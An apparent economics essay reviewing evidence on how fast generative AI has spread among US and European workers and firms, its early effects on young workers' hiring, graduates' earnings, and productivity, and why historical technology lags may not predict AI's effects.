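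These numbers can all be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a country has 95 firms with 10 workers each and 5 firms with 400 each. If 15 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, 19 percent of firms have adopted it. Those firms employ 59 percent of workers, and if half of their staff use AI, 30 percent of workers do.

About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ 56 percent of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a longer set of AI questions that the Census Bureau asked around the end of 2025. It also finds that 18 percent of firms used AI, but the figure rises to 32 percent when each firm is weighted by its employment.

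Surveys also differ in what they count as using AI. In February 2026, half of the US employees Gallup surveyed said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Fortune (2026) gives 21 percent for 2023.

Estimates of AI use also depend on who answers the survey. About a tenth of the firms in the Census survey say they don't know whether they use AI, and some employees use it without telling their managers, but executives may feel pressure to report that their firm is keeping up. The Census Bureau's longer AI questionnaire had a response rate of only about 10 percent, and nobody knows whether firms that use AI were more or less likely to reply.

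Payment records avoid faulty survey answers but cover a narrower sample. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for AI in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses. That is probably an overstatement, since Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of employers and the Census figure for the same month was about 24 percent.

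For most purposes, the worker survey is the best guide to how many people use AI at work, and the Census survey is the best guide to how many firms use it. There is little doubt that adoption is rising, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one of three worker surveys it tracks has recorded a fall.

### Computers, the internet and AI at equal ages

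The spread of generative AI can be compared most directly with that of earlier technologies among workers. The Census Bureau asked workers about computers starting in 1984 and about the internet starting in 1997, in supplements to the Current Population Survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming modeled their question about generative AI on the one about computers. Esposito and Zhang take the older results from publications by the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. They measure adoption of computers from 1977, when the first mass-market PCs appeared, and of the internet from 1995.

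For generative AI, the count of completed years starts in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the last column, it starts with ChatGPT instead.

| Years | Computers, from 1977 | Internet, from 1995 | Generative AI, from GPT-2 | Generative AI, from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | 33% (Aug. 2024) |
| 2 | | 16% (1997) | | 35% (May 2025) |
| 3 | | | | 45% (May 2026) |
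| 5 | | 26% (2000) | 33% (Aug. 2024) | |
| 6 | | 42% (2001) | 35% (May 2025) | |
| 7 | 25% (1984) | | 45% (May 2026) | |
| 8 | | 42% (2003) | | |
| 12 | 37% (1989) | | | |
| 16 | 46% (1993) | | | |
| 26 | 56% (2003) | | | |

Generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet did, and much faster than computers did, if we count from the release of GPT-2. If we count from the release of ChatGPT, it has spread much faster than both, reaching a level of use at work in three and a half years that the internet had not reached in eight.

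ChatGPT seems a better starting point than GPT-2 for measuring the spread of generative AI at work. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text, but few people could have used it to do their job. For the same reason, 1977 seems too early a starting point for computers, because the PCs of that year sold largely to hobbyists. Measured from the IBM PC's release in 1981, computers reached 25 percent of workers in three years, which makes their spread look at least as fast as the early internet's. But few workplaces had a PC by 1984, so many of those workers were presumably using terminals connected to older, larger machines.

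The internet figures are also odd, because use at work jumped from 26 to 42 percent between 2000 and 2001 and then stayed there for two years. This suggests that the two surveys didn't measure exactly the same thing. If the 2000 figure is too low, the early internet spread at closer to AI's pace than the table shows, but if the 2001 figure is too high, AI has spread faster whichever start date is used.

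The pattern is similar at home. Esposito and Zhang estimate that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI in the fifth and sixth years after GPT-2. Household internet access reached that level in its fifth year, PC ownership in its 22nd and electric service in its 26th. This comparison slightly understates AI's relative speed, because a household counts as connected even if only one member goes online.

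AI can appear to have spread more slowly than the internet when adoption is measured by firms rather than workers. Nearly all large American workplaces had basic internet access within five years of its commercial opening. In October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release and more than seven after GPT-2's, only 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Part of the gap arises because the Census question covers recent use in a business function rather than access, and executive surveys put AI much closer to the internet. Still, the evidence that AI is the fastest-spreading technology is much stronger for workers than for employers.

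### Hours, tasks and daily use

Growth in the use of generative AI at work since 2024 has come from new users rather than heavier use. Bick and colleagues find that the average time users spend with it for work each week has been flat since November 2024. According to Jeffrey Allen, 41 percent of workers used it for their job in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16 percent used any AI at work daily in August 2026. Executives seem to be light users too, averaging 1.5 hours a week in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in four countries.

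Bick and colleagues also measured use task by task. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation, from a US Labor Department database, and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. With this information, the effect of AI on output can be written as

$$\text{productivity gain} = \sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is task $t$'s share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and $g_t$ is how much more productive AI makes them. If writing reports is 5 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people who write them use AI, and AI makes those people 25 percent more productive, the national gain is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.5 percent. The share of workers who use AI for anything at all doesn't appear in the formula.

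Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI. But only about 3 percent of tasks have more than half of the people who do them using AI, and no task passes 70 percent. Even the most common use, reading documents for technical information, reaches only 61 percent. Adoption ranges from 87 percent among computer and information research scientists to 5 percent among animal caretakers. Some of these groups contain only a few dozen respondents, so the extremes are less reliable than the overall pattern.

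AI use inside firms is similarly narrow. Bonney and colleagues asked about 15 business functions and found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

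The time saved is accordingly modest. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers in the United States and six European countries how much time AI had saved them in the past week. American workers reported savings equal to 2.3 percent of all working time, counting non-users as zero. Since 43 percent of them used AI, that is roughly 5 percent per user, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. In the European countries, the savings across all workers were between 1.0 and 1.8 percent.

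Workers may well use generative AI more as they gain practice. Those who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which fits the idea that the first use is the hardest to learn. But keen users probably also started earlier, and average weekly hours of use have so far stayed flat.

### Agents that carry out whole tasks

An AI agent is a system that can open files, run programs and work through many steps after a single request. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025, mainly for writing software. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. OpenAI employed or paid all six researchers.

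The table compares people who used either ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to mid-June 2026. Tokens are the small units of text that a model produces.

| Type of user | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the tokens produced |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organization | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

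These are shares of OpenAI's own customers, so the share of all workers who use Codex is much lower than 17 percent. Agents also produce a lot of text while they work, so the token shares exaggerate how much useful work they do. Still, more than 10 percent of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of people with personal accounts who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, though it could still be small.

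Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption would look similar everywhere if it depended only on what the model can do, since all three groups can use the same model. They attribute the differences to access to files, workers' skills, managers' expectations and how the work is checked. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use, know the tools well and learn from each other. Their work is also unusually well suited to the tools, which explains part of the gap, but use has grown quickly in the company's legal and other non-technical roles too.

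Delegating work to AI is more common than using dedicated agents. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, the research organization Epoch AI found that one in five delegate work to AI. Businesses that build Anthropic's Claude models into their own software mostly use them to delegate work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified 77 percent of this use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude's website.

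Chatbots resemble basic internet access, which spread within a few years. Agents are closer to the internet's advanced business uses, which spread more slowly and required firms to change how they worked.

### Why it spread quickly

Users needed almost no new equipment for generative AI. A worker with a phone or an office computer could start using ChatGPT the day it came out and give it instructions in ordinary language. The basic versions were free, whereas getting online in the 1990s cost money.

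Users also get improvements to AI automatically. A factory owner who bought motors in 1905 had to buy new ones to benefit from better designs. AI companies run their models in their own data centers, so an improved model can reach hundreds of millions of people as soon as the company releases it. This removes much of the delay of replacing old equipment, but people still have to reorganize their work.

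Employers have a large influence on whether workers use AI. In *Mind the Gap*, workers whose firms encouraged AI use and provided the tools were much more likely to use it, while training made no clear difference. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used AI, compared with 32 percent of European workers. Differences in encouragement, occupation, industry and firm size together statistically account for nearly all of that gap. But firms may encourage AI where it is already useful, so encouragement probably has a smaller effect than these results suggest.

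Epoch AI similarly finds that among employed people who use AI, 76 percent of those whose employer pays for it use it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38 percent of those on free versions.

### What slows firms down

Somebody usually has to check what AI produces, and checking can cost more than the AI itself. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm compares the two ways of doing a task that takes a person one hour:

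$$\text{use AI if} \quad c + w v < w$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $c$ is the cost of computing, and $v$ is the hours a person spends reviewing and correcting the result. At $40 an hour, with $2 of computing and half an hour of review, AI costs $22 and the firm uses it. If the review takes a full hour, AI costs $42, and the firm would not use it even if computing were free. For such tasks, more reliable models can therefore speed up adoption, but cheaper ones can't.

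Privacy and liability hold back other uses. Exposure scores predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use generative AI, but only 17 percent do. Bick and colleagues think sensitive records are a large part of the reason, although these workers may also have less experience with new software. Adoption is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where mistakes are expensive.

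Firms may also lack the information that a model needs. A chatbot can improve a paragraph that a worker pastes in, but to handle an insurance claim it needs the policy, the customer's history and the firm's unwritten rules. These are often scattered across old systems or known only to staff. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to modernize their data and reorganize before they can use AI for complex work. This complementary investment is likely to take much longer than signing up for an account.

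Computing capacity is a newer constraint. Carollo and colleagues report that demand for some data-center inputs, such as memory chips, has outstripped production capacity and raised prices. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang, but new data centers take time to build. In 2025 Appel and colleagues found that business customers were not very sensitive to price, so the cost of computing was probably not holding most of them back at the time. Agents could change that, because they use far more computing than chatbots. The median researcher at OpenAI produced more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

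## Wages and employment since generative AI arrived

By late 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists had found no clear effect of generative AI on total employment or average pay. The best evidence of harm concerns Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations whose tasks language models can do. By June 2026 their employment was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in other occupations. This was mostly because employers hired fewer people in this group. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, and adjusting for education roughly halves the estimate.

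### Young workers in payroll records

The 19 percent figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company that covers more than 26 million workers at American firms. The study first came out in August 2025, and a revision a year later extended the data to June 2026. Its main sample is firms with ADP records for every month since January 2021, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers.

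They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each task. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

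Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment at all ages grew 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed group.

The study became known for a slightly smaller number, 16 percent, which came from a different calculation that removed anything affecting a whole firm at once. On the simple measure above, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next 11 months. The firm-adjusted estimates still point to a decline, but they have become less reliable. Their precision varies with the sample of firms, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their matching of job codes.

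The gap comes from fewer hires rather than more departures. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Roughly the reverse happened to telephone operators in the 1920s, when women who already had the job suffered and those just starting work mostly found other jobs. However, other researchers have found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

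Many young people seem to have gone into other occupations. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in exposed ones. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent for people aged 35 to 40. Young women fared worse than young men, mainly because more of them work in exposed occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month.

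Pay has moved much less than employment. Base pay grew at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and the starting pay of young new hires was not obviously related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so cuts to these could go unnoticed. Employers are also usually slow to change base pay and can more easily leave a vacancy unfilled.

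The most specific evidence that AI has slowed employment growth among young workers comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand a task over to its Claude models or work through it with them. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Working through tasks with Claude had no such relationship with young workers' employment, and it was associated with small gains for workers over 40. Higher interest rates or poor schooling during the pandemic would not obviously produce this pattern. But tasks that are easy to hand to a model may also be easy to standardize or send abroad, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

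### How much of the gap survives adjustment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap | Standard error |
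|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| How common remote work is in the occupation | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The estimate depends mainly on whether it adjusts for education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so it is hard to compare exposed and unexposed jobs with similar workers. If AI is good at what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate, without that adjustment, is closer to the truth. If employers want fewer young graduates for some other reason, the smaller, adjusted estimate is closer. The estimate with all controls is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

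Among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and rose in those least exposed. This pattern favors AI over education as the explanation, since a general problem with recent graduates would not produce it. Among occupations that employ mostly graduates, however, young people's employment fell overall and differed less by exposure.

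The pandemic complicates the timing. Jobs exposed to AI held up unusually well in 2020, and employment of young workers in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points came before ChatGPT and returned the gap to its 2018 and 2019 level. If employment were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. Still, because relative employment was already falling before ChatGPT, the earlier data are a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

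The payroll sample is also unrepresentative, which I think is the most serious problem for anyone who wants a national figure.

ADP's clients include relatively few small firms and have a larger share of exposed jobs than the country as a whole. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is nationwide, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gap in ADP's payroll data for the same period was 13.2 points.

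The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP payroll records and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, while the ADP records show it growing slightly slower. Part of this discrepancy may come from the Census Bureau's revisions to its population estimates. The 19 percent figure is therefore credible for white-collar industries but probably too large for the whole country.

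Other sources also suggest a gap, but its size remains uncertain. Esposito and Zhang report that a tracker run by the data company Revelio Labs, which applies the same method to online professional profiles, put the gap at 20 percent for the youngest workers in August 2026. The tracker also showed a 7 percent gap for workers of all ages, which the payroll records don't show. Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed industries in government records right after ChatGPT's release. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that, after adjustment, some of that trend may have started before the release.

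### Graduates with exposed majors

Tucker is also a coauthor of *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), which reports the largest estimated effect on earnings. The paper measures the exposure of college majors instead of jobs, by averaging the exposure scores of the occupations that recent graduates of each major typically entered. A major whose graduates mostly become programmers would score higher than one whose graduates mostly become nurses. The scores come from the period before ChatGPT, so graduates who later avoid exposed jobs don't change them. The paper then tracks graduates' employment and earnings in a Census Bureau data set.

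*Graduating into Disruption*, published by the Census Bureau in September 2026, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for the most exposed new graduates. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

That shift helps explain why the result is consistent with the stable base pay in the ADP records. If a computer science graduate joins a retailer instead of a software company, average earnings for the major fall, even though neither employer has changed what it pays. Researchers can see this loss when they track people rather than occupations.

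The main difficulty is that majors differ in more than their exposure to AI. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back in 2022 and 2023, which would have hurt computer science graduates even without chatbots. The estimate is also relative.

### Danish workers and firms that adopted AI

A more direct approach is to ask workers whether they use AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation, then compared how AI users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release.

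Earnings and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction by December 2024. The result holds for daily users, for those who reported large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged AI use also hired, lost and paid workers, including those early in their careers, much as other workplaces did. Rigid pay and employment rules are unlikely to fully explain these results, because most of these workers negotiate their pay every year and Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

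AI did change the work people do. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output, compared with 8 percent at workplaces that did not promote it. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Too few people moved to raise average earnings, and people often change occupation because someone has offered them more money, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from AI.

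Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. If AI had been replacing junior staff directly, the losses should have been larger at the adopters. Something else may have caused the decline. Or AI may have affected both groups in ways this comparison would miss, for instance if firms without chatbots put off hiring in anticipation of them or lost business to competitors that had them.

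The Danish data end in December 2024, before agents became common, but this doesn't fully explain why they differ from the American results, because the gap in the American payroll records was already large by then. The Danish study is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on their users' pay in the first two years, and somewhat weaker evidence that they did not contribute to the fall in junior hiring.

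### Studies of the whole workforce

Most studies that include workers of all ages find no effect. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in an October 14, 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival. An earlier edition of the analysis checked whether the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI was changing and whether more of the unemployed came from such jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*

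Esposito and Zhang used government data to study job gains and losses at workplaces in 72 industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that existed before ChatGPT had a net job loss equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment. This is normal turnover, no faster than in 2019 to 2022, and new workplaces more than replaced the lost jobs. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average lost 1.1 percentage points more, with a standard error of 1.9, so the difference could easily be zero.

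Neither result contradicts the payroll evidence, because the group in question is small. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. That is 4.2 percent of all workers. Their employment has fallen 21 points behind, measured against its starting level, so the missing jobs amount to

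$$0.074 \times 0.57 \times 0.21 \approx 0.9\%$$

of total employment. The industry comparison can't rule out an extra loss of almost 5 percent of employment in more exposed industries, so it would probably miss an effect of this size. As Esposito and Zhang acknowledge, their result fits a slow effect as well as no effect.

Jobs that AI creates may be even harder to see. Esposito and Zhang found no extra hiring at new workplaces in exposed industries. But they cite two studies that found more businesses starting up after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with founding a company. The increase was more than 10 percent in one study and about 20 percent in the other. Some of these founders may never hire anyone, and others may not hire for several years. If these firms grow, reinstatement could again come partly from new employers.

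### Unemployment among recent graduates

Unemployment figures for young people are more reassuring than payroll records. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Those months matter because many graduates are looking for their first job, and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

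The unemployment rate for young graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or hadn't started. This made the rate nearly two points higher, but they still found no significant increase in summer 2026.

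There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The comparison years include 2024 and 2025, so if AI was already hurting graduates by then, the baseline would include that harm. Also, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. That person would be missing from the payroll count of young programmers and would lower the average earnings of computer science majors, but would not raise unemployment.

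The 5-point fall in initial employment for exposed majors is harder to reconcile with flat unemployment. But if the most exposed majors made up a fifth of graduates, a 5-point loss among them would raise the share of all graduates without work by only 1 point, which a household survey with few recent graduates could easily miss.

### Other causes of slow hiring

Many of these results could reflect a weak market for new hires, which would hurt young people even without AI. The national hiring rate in June 2026 was still 8 percent below its pre-pandemic level, according to the Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb* (2026). When firms keep their staff but hire few new people, those without jobs suffer most. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported in Capital Analytics Associates' *Low-hire, low-fire market still strains young workers*, found that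 this slowdown alone added 2.2 percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate and 1.1 points to older workers' rate.

A general slowdown could even hit jobs exposed to AI harder. More of those jobs require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze shrinks their young workforce by a larger share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this would explain, and that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

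Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the payroll estimate. However, the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly through goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software companies. The stronger evidence against this explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

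Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for AI's apparent effect on young people's hiring. Managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see, and jobs that people can do from home tend to be exposed to AI as well. Other researchers who used online profiles and job postings found that accounting for remote work removed much of the apparent effect, though it removed little in the payroll records. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

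These causes probably explain much of the early gap. In a February 2026 update, the payroll researchers found that with their fullest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier declines were likely due to other factors. The gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, which is harder to explain without AI. A reasonable reading is that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but by much less than 19 percent nationally.

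### Missing white-collar jobs

The hiring slowdown has also affected total white-collar employment. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

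The estimate depends on extending the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present. Actual employment was about 31.9 million, against 33.4 million on the trend line. That gap would disappear if normal growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019, which might have happened for reasons such as an aging population. The actual fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend line, but it is measured from just after a hiring boom.

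The fall also began too early for AI to have started it, since very few American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in 2023. The researchers name interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes alongside AI. Entry-level postings are better evidence of an AI effect. They were 3 to 8 percent below their 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely and almost unchanged across the economy as a whole, though that average includes the pandemic hiring boom.

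### Productivity

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that American productivity growth has risen in recent years but that most of the rise predates generative AI. They think AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

Bick and colleagues found that American industries with 10 percentage points more AI use among workers had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. They found a similar relationship in Europe, where it was absent between 2015 and 2019. Neither region had a clear link between AI use and employment.

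The American estimate is too large to be AI's effect on the country. If every 10 points of adoption added 2.9 points of growth, the 43 percent of workers who used AI in early 2026 would imply a gain of more than 12 percent in three years, or about 4 percent a year from AI alone. American output per hour grew only about 2.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2025. The same workers reported saving only 2.3 percent of all working time. Industries that adopted AI quickly were probably improving for other reasons too, which would also fit the Federal Reserve economists' view of the timing.

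### Effects within four years

If the payroll results do reflect AI, it affected young people entering exposed occupations only one to three years after ChatGPT's release, depending on whether one counts to the first statistically significant decline in 2024 or to the clear gap of mid-2025. If the results for college majors are right, graduates in the most exposed majors had lower earnings in under four years, which is the only sign so far of an effect on pay. In Denmark, users took on new tasks within two years, and a small number moved to better-paid occupations.

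No study has yet convincingly found that generative AI affects experienced workers as a group, average pay or total employment, so nobody has shown how long any such effect takes to appear.

A decline that began in 2024 would be surprisingly fast, because in August of that year only a third of American workers used generative AI for their job, most of them for a small part of it. Either AI reduced hiring almost as soon as firms adopted it, which the Danish comparison of adopters and non-adopters contradicts, or employers hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve. In the second case, the effect on jobs would have come before AI was doing much of the work. The data from 2025 and 2026 deserve more weight than the earlier data, since AI use was wider and the hiring gap was still growing.

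## Whether the earlier delays can be used to forecast AI's effects

The delays of 25, 40 or 80 years between earlier technologies and their main effects on productivity are poor forecasts for AI. Each delay combines several waits, and AI removes nearly all of some of them because it is delivered as software. A firm that wants to use AI doesn't have to wait for a power line or a new building, but it still has to reorganize its work, and its employees still have to learn new skills or find other jobs. Nobody knows yet how long those two steps will take, and published scenarios for 2030 range from almost no effect to a third more output.

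### Five causes of delay

| Cause of delay | Earlier example | Does delivery as software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access and lower prices | Electricity became cheap for most American factories only after about 1914 | Mostly, in rich countries |
| Waiting for better products | Efficient high-pressure steam engines came decades after Watt's | Partly |
| Waiting for old equipment to wear out | Owners kept steam-driven factories that still worked | Almost completely |
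| Reorganizing work | Factories needed new layouts to benefit fully from motors | No, though AI might speed it up |
| Retraining or retirement of workers | Telephone operators' skills lost their value when exchanges became automatic | No |

Access to cheap power explains a large part of electricity's delay, since factories near hydropower gained within a decade or two while others had to wait. Access explains little of AI's delay in rich countries, where anyone with a phone or an office computer can use a chatbot, but it still matters elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

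The wait for better products is harder to judge. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the lag from a breakthrough to a first usable product shrank from 14 years for electricity to six for both computing and AI. For AI, they count from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019. But the IBM PC and ChatGPT better match when computing and AI came into use at work, and counting them as the first usable products makes the lag ten years for both. So there is no clear sign that inventors now turn breakthroughs into products faster than they did in the 1970s.

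Because AI is software, every customer can use a new model on the day of its release, but developers still have to make the improvements first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Users may still be waiting for a product good enough for this kind of work.

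Software does most to reduce the delay caused by old equipment. In the earlier example, a factory owner kept an old plant that cost $100 a unit to run because a new electric one would have cost $105. If AI cuts an office's running costs from $100 to $90 and the subscription adds $1, the office saves $9 and has no reason to wait. The equipment that AI companies need also takes less time to build than factories did. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that firms can finance computing capacity on a world market and build it in a year or two.

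That comparison leaves out the cost of reorganizing. If new procedures, training and data cleaning add another $10 a unit, AI costs $101 a unit and the office puts off adopting it. Many firms that bought computers faced such costs, as did American manufacturers that adopted AI early.

Individual firms have usually taken years rather than decades to reorganize around digital technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the returns to computers in large American firms took five to seven years to build up, though some of their estimates fit a shorter delay. Norwegian firms responded to broadband within a few years of getting it. These delays are better guides to AI than the four decades usually cited for electricity, which included a long wait for cheap power and new buildings.

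How a technology is delivered does not affect how quickly workers can change occupations. Korinek and colleagues studied unemployed Americans from cognitive occupations, which they define as management, professional, sales and office jobs. Between 2010 and 2019, only 19 percent of those who found work took a job outside this group. The figure was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. Displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, and those who change occupation lose the most.

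Slow workforce turnover matters more as a cause of delay when a technology is adopted quickly. If careers last 40 years, retirement replaces the whole workforce during a 40-year transition, but only an eighth of it during a five-year one. If AI is adopted quickly, more of the adjustment would fall on people who already have jobs, as it did on telephone operators.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

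The most ambitious case for faster effects depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is now. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view common among people who work on AI safety that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, quickly become far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, and then transform the world much faster than electricity or the internet did. Some who hold this view expect a century of technological progress in a decade.

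A more modest version of the argument needs only today's AI agents or slightly better ones. These agents can read a firm's old software, move its records into a new format, write programs that connect two systems and draft new procedures. If much of the cost of reorganization is this kind of work, AI makes reorganization cheaper. That would be a change from earlier general purpose technologies, which did little of the work needed to adopt them. An electric motor, for example, couldn't redesign a factory.

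The evidence so far is mixed. The heavy use of agents by OpenAI's own staff could mean that the way other firms are organized holds them back, or it could be a preview of what those firms will do once they copy OpenAI's methods. The quick uptake among OpenAI's non-technical staff slightly favors the second reading.

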